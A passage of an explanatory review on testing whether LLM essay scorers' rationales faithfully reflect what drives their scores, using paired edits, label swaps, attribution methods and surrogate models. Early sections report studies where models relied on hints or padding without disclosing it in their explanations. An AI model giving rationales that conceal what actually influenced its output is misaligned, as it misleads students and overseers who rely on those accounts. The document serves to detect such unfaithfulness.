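Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Xiong and colleagues used to compare scoring prompts, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but part of it may arise because the questions told the models to select one answer and gave them little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, a testing program that keeps only the final rationale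 may be discarding the text in which an influence is easiest to see.

Training can also increase a model's use of hints without leading it to disclose them. Chen and colleagues, as reported by Young, found that when reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, made models rely on hints more, the models mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

None of these rates applies directly to scoring. A model might be less likely to mention length or an informal tone than a planted hint, because these features are spread over the student's whole response rather than contained in one sentence that the model can refer to. The multiple-choice studies can't show whether this is true.

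### Changing the label and keeping the texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, bring the test closer to scoring by examining LLMs that judge written texts. Their requirement is that a label with no information about quality should change neither the verdict nor the explanation. For the verdict, this means

P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

The judges compared two summaries of the same document and explained their choice. In most of the tests, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels in five ways:

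- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: labels that state whether an LLM or an older summarizing program wrote each text.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: a credible badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-After: swapped labels first, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

They also padded one summary with redundant text. Five small models with 7 to 9 billion weights served as judges, each under three sets of instructions. Under the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. Under the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, required the judge to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. The judge could not then change the notes, and had to derive its scores and verdict from them alone. The ranges below cover the five judges.

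| Result | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Notes fixed before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called equivalent summaries a tie when there were no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict when the correct labels replaced the swapped ones | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts toward a padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations whose wording favored the padded summary | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

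Listing criteria made the judges more vulnerable to padding than asking for a direct verdict did. Scoring prompts could have the same problem, because a model can reward length and cite a criterion such as completeness as the reason. Fixing the notes first reduced the effect of padding on both verdicts and explanations.

The results for labels are harder to interpret. When judges gave direct verdicts, true labels moved the verdicts entirely in the direction of the label, while swapped labels produced almost no such movement. But the two paraphrases were equivalent, so a judge could not have known which label was true, and one that simply deferred to labels should have followed the swapped ones too. Adding labels of either kind may have pushed verdicts toward one side. The revision rates have a similar weakness. No condition asked the judges to reconsider without new labels, so some may have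 changed their verdict only because they had a second chance.

Explanations also changed in cases where the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations given with and without labels, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite. Under their formula, those values would mean the two explanations were closer to opposite than to unrelated, which seems unlikely for two comments on the same summaries. The wording measure is easier to believe. When the verdict stayed the same, Mistral-7B's explanations leaned toward the label in about 43% of cases, and those of three other judges did so in no more than 10%.

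The remedy is promising, but the experiment's design somewhat favors it. Fixed notes led to more ties, and a tie was the right answer for most of these pairs. A scorer that has to give a single essay a number cannot declare a tie. The printed prompt also shows the labels next to the texts while the judge writes its notes, so a label could affect which evidence goes into them. Fixing the notes only prevents the judge from revising them later. The texts were summaries, not student work, and the results have no confidence intervals.

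A scoring program could similarly adapt AutoSCORE by withholding the student's response from the second model call. Any label or padding could then affect the score only by influencing which evidence the first call selects, and reviewers can inspect that selection.

### A paired test for a scoring prompt

The same logic works for student responses. Developers change one thing that the rubric ignores and one thing that it names, then compare what happens to the score and the rationale:

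1. Score a set of responses several times without changing anything, to find how often scores differ by chance.
2. Copy each response and change one feature that the rubric ignores, such as its length, its spelling or a label describing the student.
3. Make another copy and change one feature that the rubric names. Keep the length and style as close to the original as possible.
4. Score every copy in a separate session, so that the model cannot compare versions.
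5. Compare each copy's score and rationale with the original's. Readers who do not know which version they have should record the reasons in each rationale.

For the panda response, which earns a 2, the versions could be these:

| Version | Correct score | What the rationale should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences A, B and C | 2 | A likeness, a difference and no explicit connection |
| C becomes three times as long but still has no content | 2 | The same reasons |
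| Five words contain spelling errors | 2 | The same reasons |
| A note states that the student attends a selective school | 2 | The same reasons and no mention of the school |
| An empty sentence of equal length replaces B | 1 | Only a likeness |
| B now begins "Unlike pandas and koalas" | 3 | A likeness, a difference and the connection between them |

Deleting B would be a poor test because it would also shorten the response. If the score fell, the developers could not tell whether the missing difference or the shorter length had caused it.

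Suppose that developers lengthen the closing remarks of 200 responses and 30 scores rise. When they rescore the same responses without lengthening them, only 4 scores rise, so length probably explains about 26 of the increases. If only 2 of the 30 rationales mention length and the others praise "fuller development", most of the rationales omit the influence of length. If all 30 mention length, they may well be faithful, but the scoring violates the rubric, and better explanations would not fix that.

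Changing something that the rubric names can expose a different problem. Suppose we replace B with an empty sentence. If the rationale correctly states that the response no longer contains a difference, but the score stays at 2, then that rationale cannot be the reason for the score.

A scorer that passes gives weaker evidence than one that fails, because the score and the rationale both depend on the response and may change together even if neither affects the other. When the rationale comes before the score, developers can test whether it affects the score by editing it. They stop the model after it writes that the student "states a difference", change this to "states no difference", and let the model continue to the score. If the score is still 2, the model did not rely on that statement. Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the reasoning of Claude models in this way and found,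 according to Young, that the effect on the answer varied substantially by task. Developers can edit the rationale if they run the model on their own machines, but a commercial API may not allow it.

In another test, developers ask the scorer what small edit would change the score it gave, then make the edit and see whether the score changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at proposing edits that change their decisions. It also reports that when prompts guided the models with a rationale, the edits were smaller and looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful to the models' decisions. Developers can also delete the sentences that a rationale cites. On this test, *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) found LLM rationales substantially less faithful than SHAP.

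The label test has a precedent in education. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes how Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student writing with different profiles of the writer. Scores were lower when the profile mentioned a low income or an under-performing public school. The order of prompts within a conversation also mattered, so the procedure uses separate sessions. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current scorers.

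Whole-number scores can hide a small bias. *Justice in Judgment* (2025), a study of LLM reviews of research papers, found that some final ratings looked neutral while finer-grained scores favored authors from prestigious institutions. Developers with access to token probabilities should therefore record them. If the note about a selective school raises the probability of a 3 from 0.1 to 0.4, the panda response still gets a 2, but the same increase might raise the score of a response closer to the boundary.

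### What happens when researchers alter responses

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) changed essays by English learners by correcting or adding errors, making the language simpler or more complex, and shuffling the sentences, then compared the resulting scores and feedback. On essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, the fine-tuned model DeBERTa's scores matched human ratings much better than GPT-4's did when it was prompted without examples (QWK of 0.741 against 0.380). But shuffling all the sentences lowered DeBERTa's average score by only 0.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. DeBERTa's scores therefore barely reflected organization, even though the rubric includes it.

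The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo score a second set of essays and give feedback on them. Three annotators compared the feedback on the original and altered versions without seeing the essays. They detected the change in all cases where the language had become more complex, in 68% of those with added spelling errors, and in 20% of those with sentences shuffled across the whole essay. Wang and colleagues suggest that many originals were already disorganized enough to receive the same advice. That is plausible. A rationale full of standard advice is hard to test because advice such as "improve your transitions" fits almost any student essay and so seldom changes when the essay does.

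Small models can fail even when the altered feature is the one they have to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used pairs of chatbot responses that a model wrote and researchers checked by hand. One response in each pair was meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, a judge with 7 billion weights, passed only the satisfying response in 37.7% of 493 pairs, passed only the violating one in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Overall, it passed about 59% of the responses that should have passed and 40% of those that should have failed. A fluent rationale from such a judge would deserve little weight.

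The most detailed recent test of features that a rubric ignores has more encouraging results. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 short responses to a test of personal and professional skills, such as collaboration. Students read or watched a scenario and wrote how they would respond. The test was not meant to measure spelling, grammar or organization. Before any changes, the responses averaged 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

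| Change to the response | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole response | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill that the item measures | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Alter 30% of the characters at random | 2.98 |
| Alter 40% of the characters at random | 2.24 |
| Pair the response with another item on the same skill | 2.38 |
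| Pair the response with an item on a different skill | 1.69 |

Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer on average but barely changed the average score. Repeating the whole response lowered the average score, whereas an earlier study of another kind of language model found that repetition added 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Spelling errors had little effect until the text was close to unreadable. Off-topic responses correctly lost the most points.

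The scoring is vulnerable to the stock sentence, which students can memorize and which raised the average by 0.17 points. Reading level also had some effect at the extremes. After an LLM rewrote the responses, the average was 2.89 at about a third-grade reading level and 3.22 at about a thirteenth-grade level. The simplest versions were also shorter, so they may have lost some content. Averages can also hide changes to individual scores. If padding raised half the scores by a point and lowered the other half by a point, the average would not change.

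These results do not show that prompted scorers in general ignore padding. In the system Walsh and Ivan tested, GPT-5 models only identified features of the response, and a regression fitted to human ratings turned those features into a score. Both researchers work for the company that administers the test. They compared only scores, so the study gives no evidence about rationales.

Scorers that choose the number themselves can do much worse. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of each, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The prompt told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to grade only the content and not to penalize style. Informal language still lowered essay scores by an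 average of 1.90 points out of 10 with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90 points. The penalties in mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero.

Telling a model to ignore style is therefore no evidence that it does, and the same is true of the line about spelling, grammar and style in the panda prompt. The size of the penalty is less certain. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, using only 20 essay questions, and an argument recast in slang may lose some precision along with its formality. Both models are also older than those in the study by Walsh and Ivan, and the scoring systems differed. The contrast between the results could therefore have several causes, and a testing program has to run the test on its own scorer.

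### Similar wording

A possible alternative to rescoring is to compare a model's rationales with those of human raters. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this with emails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese. Seven LLMs scored the emails from 0 to 6 and gave their reasons. The researchers converted each rationale into an embedding and measured its cosine similarity to the embedding of one human rater's rationale for the same email. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

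Hua and colleagues' figures show that, for six of the seven models, rationales were on average more similar to the rater's when the two scores were one point apart than when they matched. These models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.62 against 0.57) and GPT-4o (0.457 against 0.452). This contradicts the paper's conclusion that similarity was consistently higher when the scores matched, although the differences are small and for one model the comparison rests on a single email. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater on scores (QWK 0.86), but its rationales were less similar to the rater's than those of OpenAI o1 (QWK 0.66).

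The measure is part of the problem, because two rationales can share nearly all their words and support different scores. For the panda response, one could state that the student "connects the two diets" and another that the student "does not connect the two diets". The researchers also removed all non-English characters before the comparison, which would have deleted any Chinese words that a rationale quoted as evidence. The same rater had supplied or selected scored examples for the models' prompts, so some of the shared language may come from those examples.

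Better measures would not remove the main limitation, because even a rationale that matched an expert's word for word would show only that the model can write what an expert would write. A model trained on enough teachers' comments could produce such a rationale even if it had based the score on the length of the student's text.

### Human explanations under the same test

Defenders of LLM scoring can fairly reply that human raters also give reasons that did not produce their scores. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined this possibility in 400 records from 10 tutors who graded 100 stories by secondary school students. Each tutor scored ten criteria, wrote comments and marked passages as evidence for particular criteria. The researchers built a formula to estimate how far the tutor's recorded reasons support the total score, then removed parts of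 the record and measured how much the result fell.

Removing the criteria of description, theme depth or characters lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average. Removing the opening, the ending or the plot lowered it by less than 1%, and removing marked passages made little difference. The number of passages a tutor marked for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. Talsania and colleagues suggest that tutors may choose passages mainly to justify a judgment they already made.

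The study does not establish this, partly because of its arithmetic. For each criterion, the formula averages a value over the marked passages:

support = (1/n) × Σ (marks for the criterion / maximum marks)

Each of the n passages contributes the same fraction, so the average equals that fraction for any n. If a tutor gave 3 marks out of 4 and marked five passages, the support is 0.75, and deleting four of the passages leaves it at 0.75. The formula would therefore make individual passages look unimportant even if the tutor had relied on every one. The researchers caution that they tested the structure of the explanations, not what caused the grades.

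The audit still gives a reason not to treat a rater's highlighted passages as a record of how the rater reached the score. This weakens any comparison that uses human rationales as the standard of faithfulness. It doesn't show that a model's rationales are faithful, and models are far easier to test than human raters. A tutor who sees the panda response twice, once with a longer closing remark, may recognize it and repeat the earlier score. A language model in a new session has no memory of the first version, so developers can have it score both versions as often as they need.

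## Tracing a score to words and sentences

An attribution is a number that measures how much a word, sentence or feature contributed to a score. Attribution methods cover the whole response, so they can reveal influences that developers would not have thought to test by editing the response one change at a time. Software usually displays the results as highlighting, with the strongest color on the text that contributed most.

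The methods compute different things, and the panda response is short enough to compare them by hand. Suppose an analyst submits every combination of its three sentences to a scorer and gets these invented results:

| Sentences kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The decimals are expected scores. To compute one, the analyst multiplies each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it and adds the results. If "2" has a probability of 0.3 and "3" has a probability of 0.7, the expected score is 2.7. One formula reproduces all eight results:

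score = A + 0.5B + 0.2C + AB

Each letter is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. The last term adds a one-point bonus for having both the likeness and the difference. Attribution methods can divide that bonus differently.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly, and an analyst needs access to the model's weights to compute it. Because a word cannot change slightly, the analyst computes the gradient for the numbers in its embedding. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) defines the simplest gradient attribution as the length of the gradient for a token's embedding. A length is never negative, so highlights based on it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the score.

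If the letters in the formula could take any value from 0 to 1, the gradients at the full response would be 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.2 for C. They add up to 3.7, one point more than the score, because the gradients for A and B each include the whole bonus. In a real model, the gradient for an important sentence can be close to zero if the score has already reached the top of the scale.

Integrated gradients avoids both problems by averaging the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual text. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

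attribution of i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

Here *x* is the input, *b* is the baseline, *f* is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full text. For the panda response, the baseline is an empty answer. The gradient for A is 1 + α, which averages 1.5 over the path. B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.2, so the attributions now add up to 2.7. The attributions sum to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) applied the method to earlier essay-scoring models with a baseline that scored zero, so each word's attribution was its share of the essay's score.

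Completeness can fail in practice. Many recent LLMs, including GPT-OSS-120B, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and the choice of parts can change abruptly along the path. When Nguyen tested a small model of this type, the sum of the attributions was far from the correct total, and holding the choice of parts fixed reduced the error substantially. An analyst can check for this by adding up the attributions and comparing the sum with the correct total.

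### Attention weights

A language model repeatedly updates the numbers that represent each token by mixing in information from other tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes. These weights are easy to extract, but researchers disagree about whether they explain the model's output.

*Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the dispute. Serrano and Smith changed the attention weights in trained models and found that the weights were only a noisy guide to which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. A large weight shows that information moved from one token to another, but later steps in the model may not use it. After the first few layers, the numbers for each token also contain information from its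 neighbors, so a weight on "plant" may partly reflect the rest of sentence A.

Zeng and colleagues compared attention weights with human judgment. Twenty people with teaching experience scored short answers and marked the words that raised or lowered each answer's quality. The researchers compared these with the words that had the largest attention weights in BERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned to score the answers. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either set. It averaged 0.252, compared with 0.149 for randomly selected words. The overlap was almost as high, at 0.248, when only the person or only the model gave the right score, so agreement about the important words is poor evidence that a score is correct.

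### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and SHAP do not need access to the model's weights. LIME deletes random parts of the response, has the model score each version, and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to versions closer to the original. Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution. If all eight versions of the panda response have equal weight, the coefficients are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. If each deleted sentence cuts a version's weight to a third, they are 1.75, 1.25 and 0.2. Both results are correct for their settings, so reports of LIME attributions should include the weighting.

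SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For sentence *i* in a response with *n* sentences, the Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of sentences that does not include *i*. |S| is the number of sentences in the set, and *v* is the score when the response contains only those sentences. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the sentences in *S* come before *i*. An analyst can therefore get the same answer by building the response one sentence at a time in every order:

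| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The averages add up to 2.7, and A and B share the bonus equally. Occlusion, which deletes one sentence at a time from the full response, gives 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2 instead, because deleting either A or B removes the whole bonus.

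Shapley values match integrated gradients and the equally weighted LIME here only because the formula is so simple. On a real scorer, the methods can rank sentences differently. Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because a response with 20 sentences has 1,048,576 combinations of sentences. SHAP software therefore scores a sample of the combinations, and its estimates can vary from run to run. Shapley values can also divide a score among measured features of the writing, such as average sentence length, instead of among sentences.

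### What C's contribution would mean

Sentence C contains nothing that the rubric credits, so the 0.2 it adds to the score suggests construct-irrelevant variance. After rescoring to rule out noise, the analyst can replace C with other empty sentences. If they all add about 0.2, the scorer is probably rewarding length or the appearance of a finished answer. If only C does, some of its words may be raising the score.

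A contribution of 0.2 can change a reported score when a testing program rounds to the nearest whole number. A response with an expected score of 2.4 gets a 2, but adding a closing remark raises it to 2.6, and it gets a 3. Students taught to end with a concluding sentence would then have an unfair advantage. If an essay is scored for organization, however, a conclusion is part of the construct, and the same 0.2 could be legitimate.

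### Scorers that write before they score

When a prompted scorer writes its rationale before the score, an attribution method may attribute much of the score to the rationale's words. Nguyen measured this effect with integrated gradients on short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered.

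Suppose the rationale for the panda response includes the words "states a difference". An analyst can keep the rationale fixed and divide the score only among the student's sentences. But when the analyst removes sentence B, the rationale still tells the model that the response states a difference, so B may get almost no credit for the score. The analyst can instead have the model write a new rationale for every altered response. This takes more computing and adds random variation, but it includes B's effect on the rationale. It is the better choice when a student appeals, because the student wants to know what in the response produced the score.

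Attribution can also explain the whole rationale. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes the combined log-probability of all the words a model generates to the words of its input. The method leaves out punctuation and formatting to reduce noise, which would be a mistake when the scoring rubric covers punctuation.

### The deletion test

Casabianca and colleagues caution that explanations from such tools are not always useful and need to be evaluated too. The usual check is a deletion test, in which the analyst removes the text with the highest attributions, scores the response again, and compares the change with the effect of removing other text of similar length. If removing the sentence with the highest attribution lowers scores by an average of 0.9 and removing a random sentence lowers them by 0.8, the attributions are only slightly better than random selection for finding text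 that affects the score.

The test's main weakness is that a shortened response may be unlike the text the model was trained on. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that altering text can have this effect and can also make the text incoherent. If sentence B began "By contrast", deleting A would leave those words with nothing to refer to, and the score might fall because the answer reads oddly. Comparison with random deletions only partly corrects for this, since important sentences may hold a text together more than others. Replacing the sentence, as in the paired test, keeps the response more natural.

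Repetition causes a different error. If a student states the likeness twice, deleting either statement may leave the score unchanged, even though the likeness is essential. The test also favors methods that work by deletion. SHAP estimates what happens when sentences are missing, so it has an advantage over explanations that people or models produce by reading.

### SHAP and sentences chosen by LLMs

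In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues applied the deletion test to classroom transcripts. They used 6,005 segments of elementary mathematics lessons, each about 15 minutes long. One expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the feedback students received. The researchers fine-tuned eight small language models on 4,775 segments and used the other 1,230 for testing. Nine LLMs scored the test segments from a prompt with an example for each score.

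For each fine-tuned model, SHAP divided the score among the sentences. Each LLM instead received the numbered sentences and a score, and had to list the ten sentences that had most influenced that score. The study therefore does not compare two explanations of the same scorer. The LLMs were also told that the score came from an expert, although a model had produced it, so they were in effect guessing what would have influenced an expert. This is a poor test of whether LLMs can report their own reasons.

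The researchers removed the ten sentences one at a time and rescored the transcript with the model that was being explained:

| Result | Fine-tuned models, SHAP | LLMs, own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the expert's rating, in points | 0.96–1.00 | 1.02–1.98 |
| Average drop in score after ten deletions, by model | 0.05–0.33 | 0.03–0.39 |
| Mean of those drops | 0.18 | 0.17 |
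| Mean drop in standard deviations of each model's scores | 0.60 | 0.17 |

These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion in favor of SHAP. The average drops in points were almost the same, and the largest was for an LLM, Qwen3 235B. The evidence for SHAP is stronger when each drop is compared with the spread of the model's scores, because the fine-tuned models gave nearly every transcript a score close to 4. Even this comparison is rough, because each average includes both increases and decreases in score, which partly cancel out.

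Comparison with random deletions gave mixed results. Removing the ten sentences that SHAP ranked highest lowered BERT large's scores by 0.33, while random deletions lowered them by 0.08. Removing the sentences that Qwen3 235B itself selected lowered its scores by 0.39, while random deletions raised them by 0.04. For DeBERTaV3 large, the most accurate model, removing the sentences that SHAP ranked highest lowered scores by only 0.05, while random deletions raised them by 0.06.

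That model was no more accurate than a guess that gave every transcript the same rating; the average error was 0.96 points for both. Even if SHAP correctly identifies which sentences moved the model's scores slightly, the result may reveal almost nothing about what makes feedback good.

The LLMs and SHAP shared, on average, only one or two of the ten sentences each selected, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.062. In the printed examples, only the LLMs chose "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side," for example, and only SHAP chose "635." The sentence about the polygon is more plausible as evidence about feedback, though not necessarily more faithful.

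The researchers also tested each type of explanation on the other type of model. Removing sentences chosen by LLMs changed the fine-tuned models' scores much less than removing those chosen by SHAP. Removing SHAP's top sentence often shifted an LLM's score, while later deletions had little further effect. These tests compare different selections on the same scorer, so they are better evidence for SHAP than the drops in the table. But SHAP had an advantage in the first test because it had been computed for the fine-tuned models, while the LLMs' choices had not. A direct test would compute SHAP values for an LLM's own scores and compare them with the sentences that the same LLM cites, but this would take a great many model calls with long transcripts.

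### Comparing highlights with a rubric

An assessor should mark the text that the rubric credits before looking at the highlights, which could otherwise influence the judgment. Comparing the two then gives three patterns:

| Pattern | Possible problem | Panda example |
|---|---|---|
| High attribution, no credit in the rubric | Construct-irrelevant variance | C contributes 0.2 |
| Credit in the rubric, little or no attribution | Construct underrepresentation | B contributes nothing |
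| High attribution and credit in the rubric | The scorer may use the right text for the wrong reason | A contributes 1.5 |

One response is too little evidence for a conclusion about a scorer, but inspecting thousands of highlighted answers is impractical. In *記述式答案採点モデルの採点基準に対する整合性の検証*, a Japanese study of whether scoring models follow their rubrics, Asazuma, Funayama and colleagues (2023) grouped answers with similar attributions so that a reviewer could check a few from each group. They used integrated gradients on a fine-tuned BERT and one short-answer question with four criteria. One criterion gave 2 points for mentioning the West, and another gave 5 points for stating that nobody else thinks exactly as you do. The model that scored the 5-point criterion agreed closely with human scores (QWK 0.915), yet the phrase "Western culture" had a strong negative attribution. The model may have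 been lowering the score for the 5-point criterion because of words that earned credit under the 2-point one, a possible problem that the agreement figure did not reveal.

Highlights work poorly for some criteria. In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*, Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025) had four experts and GPT-4o mini score middle school writing on eight narrow criteria and select the supporting text. For transitions, the experts' example selections were individual words, while GPT-4o mini selected whole sentences. No particular words showed how paragraphs were organized, so one expert selected the entire first paragraph and the model selected every paragraph. When an essay had no conclusion, the expert selected nothing and the model selected the whole essay. A highlight cannot mark a missing conclusion, though that may be the main reason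 for a low score. GPT-4o mini also generated its selections as text, so they are not attributions and need the same tests as a rationale.

Teachers often want something other than highlighted words. In a survey of more than 70 educators by Schlippe and colleagues, described in *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (2024), most preferred explanations of short-answer scores that showed how the student's answer matched a model answer. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant* (2026), Keulemans, Meller and colleagues built a system that provides a written explanation for each rubric criterion, which they judged more promising than highlights. Four of the seven teaching assistants who tried it were concerned about the amount of reading. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations do not directly show how the model reached its score.

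Highlights may still help people score. Zeng and colleagues showed five graders the words with high attention weights. These graders reached a QWK of 0.74 with the official scores, compared with 0.71 for five graders without highlights, but took 55 seconds per answer instead of 42. With such small groups, the gain in agreement could easily be due to chance.

Even an accurate attribution shows where the credit came from but not why. The panda values of 1.5 and 1.0 do not show that the scorer gives a difference alone 0.5 where the rubric gives 1, or that it gives the combination 2.5 where the rubric gives 2. The analyst has to look at the scores for the separate combinations to find these discrepancies.

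Sentence A could also contribute 1.5 to the scores from two different scorers for different reasons. One might give credit for the point that pandas and koalas have similar diets, while the other gives credit to any sentence that names both animals and includes the word "plant". The highlights would be identical for both scorers. An analyst could tell the scorers apart by changing A to say that neither animal ever eats a plant. The first scorer should then no longer give credit for the shared diet, but the second would still give its credit.

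## Approximating the scorer with measurable features of writing

Highlights explain one response at a time. To find out what a scorer rewards in general, an analyst can measure features such as length, vocabulary and punctuation in thousands of responses and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, that predicts the scorer's output from those measurements. If its predictions are close enough, the way it uses the features is evidence about the scorer.

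### Fitting a surrogate and checking its fidelity

The order of the steps matters:

1. Score a large set of responses with the model under study.
2. Compute the same named features for every response.
3. Set some responses aside. On the rest, fit a surrogate that predicts the model's scores from the features.
4. Compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's scores on the responses set aside.
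5. If the two are close, measure how much each feature contributes to the predictions.

The surrogate has to be trained on the language model's scores, because one trained on human scores would explain how the raters score. Unlike an engine such as e-rater, which computes an essay's score from its features, the surrogate uses features to explain scores the model has already given.

The usual measure of fidelity in step 4 is

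R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

Here *y* is the model's score for response *i*, *ŷ* is the surrogate's prediction of that score, and *ȳ* is the model's average score. Suppose the model gives four responses scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the surrogate predicts 1.2, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.6. The squared errors add up to 0.30 and the squared distances of the model's scores from their average add up to 2, so R² is 0.85. A surrogate that predicted the average for every response would have an R² of 0.

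Fidelity is separate from agreement with human raters. If a scorer ignored content and gave a point for every 50 words, a surrogate could reproduce its scores almost perfectly, even if they matched the raters' scores poorly. A surrogate would also have low fidelity if the scorer agreed closely with raters but depended on qualities that none of the features capture.

Researchers used this approach before prompted scorers existed. In *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, Kumar and Boulanger (2020) applied explainability methods to neural essay scorers. They considered scores for the separate parts of a rubric the first layer of explanation, and objected that most research predicted only overall scores. A companion paper, *SHAPed automated essay scoring* (Boulanger and Kumar, 2020), used SHAP to approximate a complex scorer of one such part, organization.

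### Six scorers and 61 features

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) is the most thorough recent example. The study used three writing items from grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses to each. Human raters had scored every response on two traits, Expression and Conventions. The researchers fine-tuned a separate DeBERTa model on these scores for each combination of item and trait. The six models agreed with the raters at QWK values of about 0.78 to 0.89.

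Software then computed 61 features of each response, including sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, use of transitions and punctuation problems. Some features were composites. "Evidence strength", for example, combined the frequency of words that refer to a text with a measure of how complete the response was. The researchers tried four ways of predicting DeBERTa's scores from these features:

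| Approach | How it used the features | R² across the six scorers | Responses used to compute R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-based composites | Averaged them into six groups chosen in advance, such as syntax and cohesion | 0.33–0.57 | The same ones used for fitting |
| Empirical clusters | Averaged features that were strongly correlated | 0.26–0.55 | The same ones used for fitting |
| Factor analysis | Estimated up to eight underlying dimensions | 0.43–0.86 | The same ones used for fitting |
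| Random forest | Used each feature individually | 0.81–0.95 | The 20% set aside |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts responses by a series of tests, such as whether a response has more than four sentences. The forest had the highest fidelity for all six scorers, even though it was the only approach tested on responses it had not been fitted to. An analyst who chose the theory-based groups because they were easy to understand would be interpreting a model that missed around half of the variation in DeBERTa's scores.

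It is unclear why the forest did better. A forest can represent thresholds and combinations of features, but this one also had all the individual measurements, while the other three approaches worked from summaries. Averaging the measurements may have destroyed information. For example, easier text has a higher Flesch Reading Ease score but a lower Flesch–Kincaid grade level, so averaging the two without reversing one would largely cancel them out, and Hemenway and Wolfe don't describe reversing either. A linear regression on all 61 individual features would help show whether a forest is needed to match DeBERTa's scoring this closely.

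DeBERTa may have been trained on the 20% of responses that were held out from the forest's training. A testing program that wants to explain scores for next year's students should check fidelity on responses not used to train either model.

### What the features revealed

Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP to divide each of the forest's predictions among the features. The importance of feature *j* is its average contribution across *N* responses, ignoring the sign:

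I_j = (1/N) × Σ |φ_ij|

A feature that adds 0.3 points to half the responses and subtracts 0.3 from the other half has an importance of 0.3. The ranking shows how much a feature moves the predictions, but an analyst needs the signed values to see the direction.

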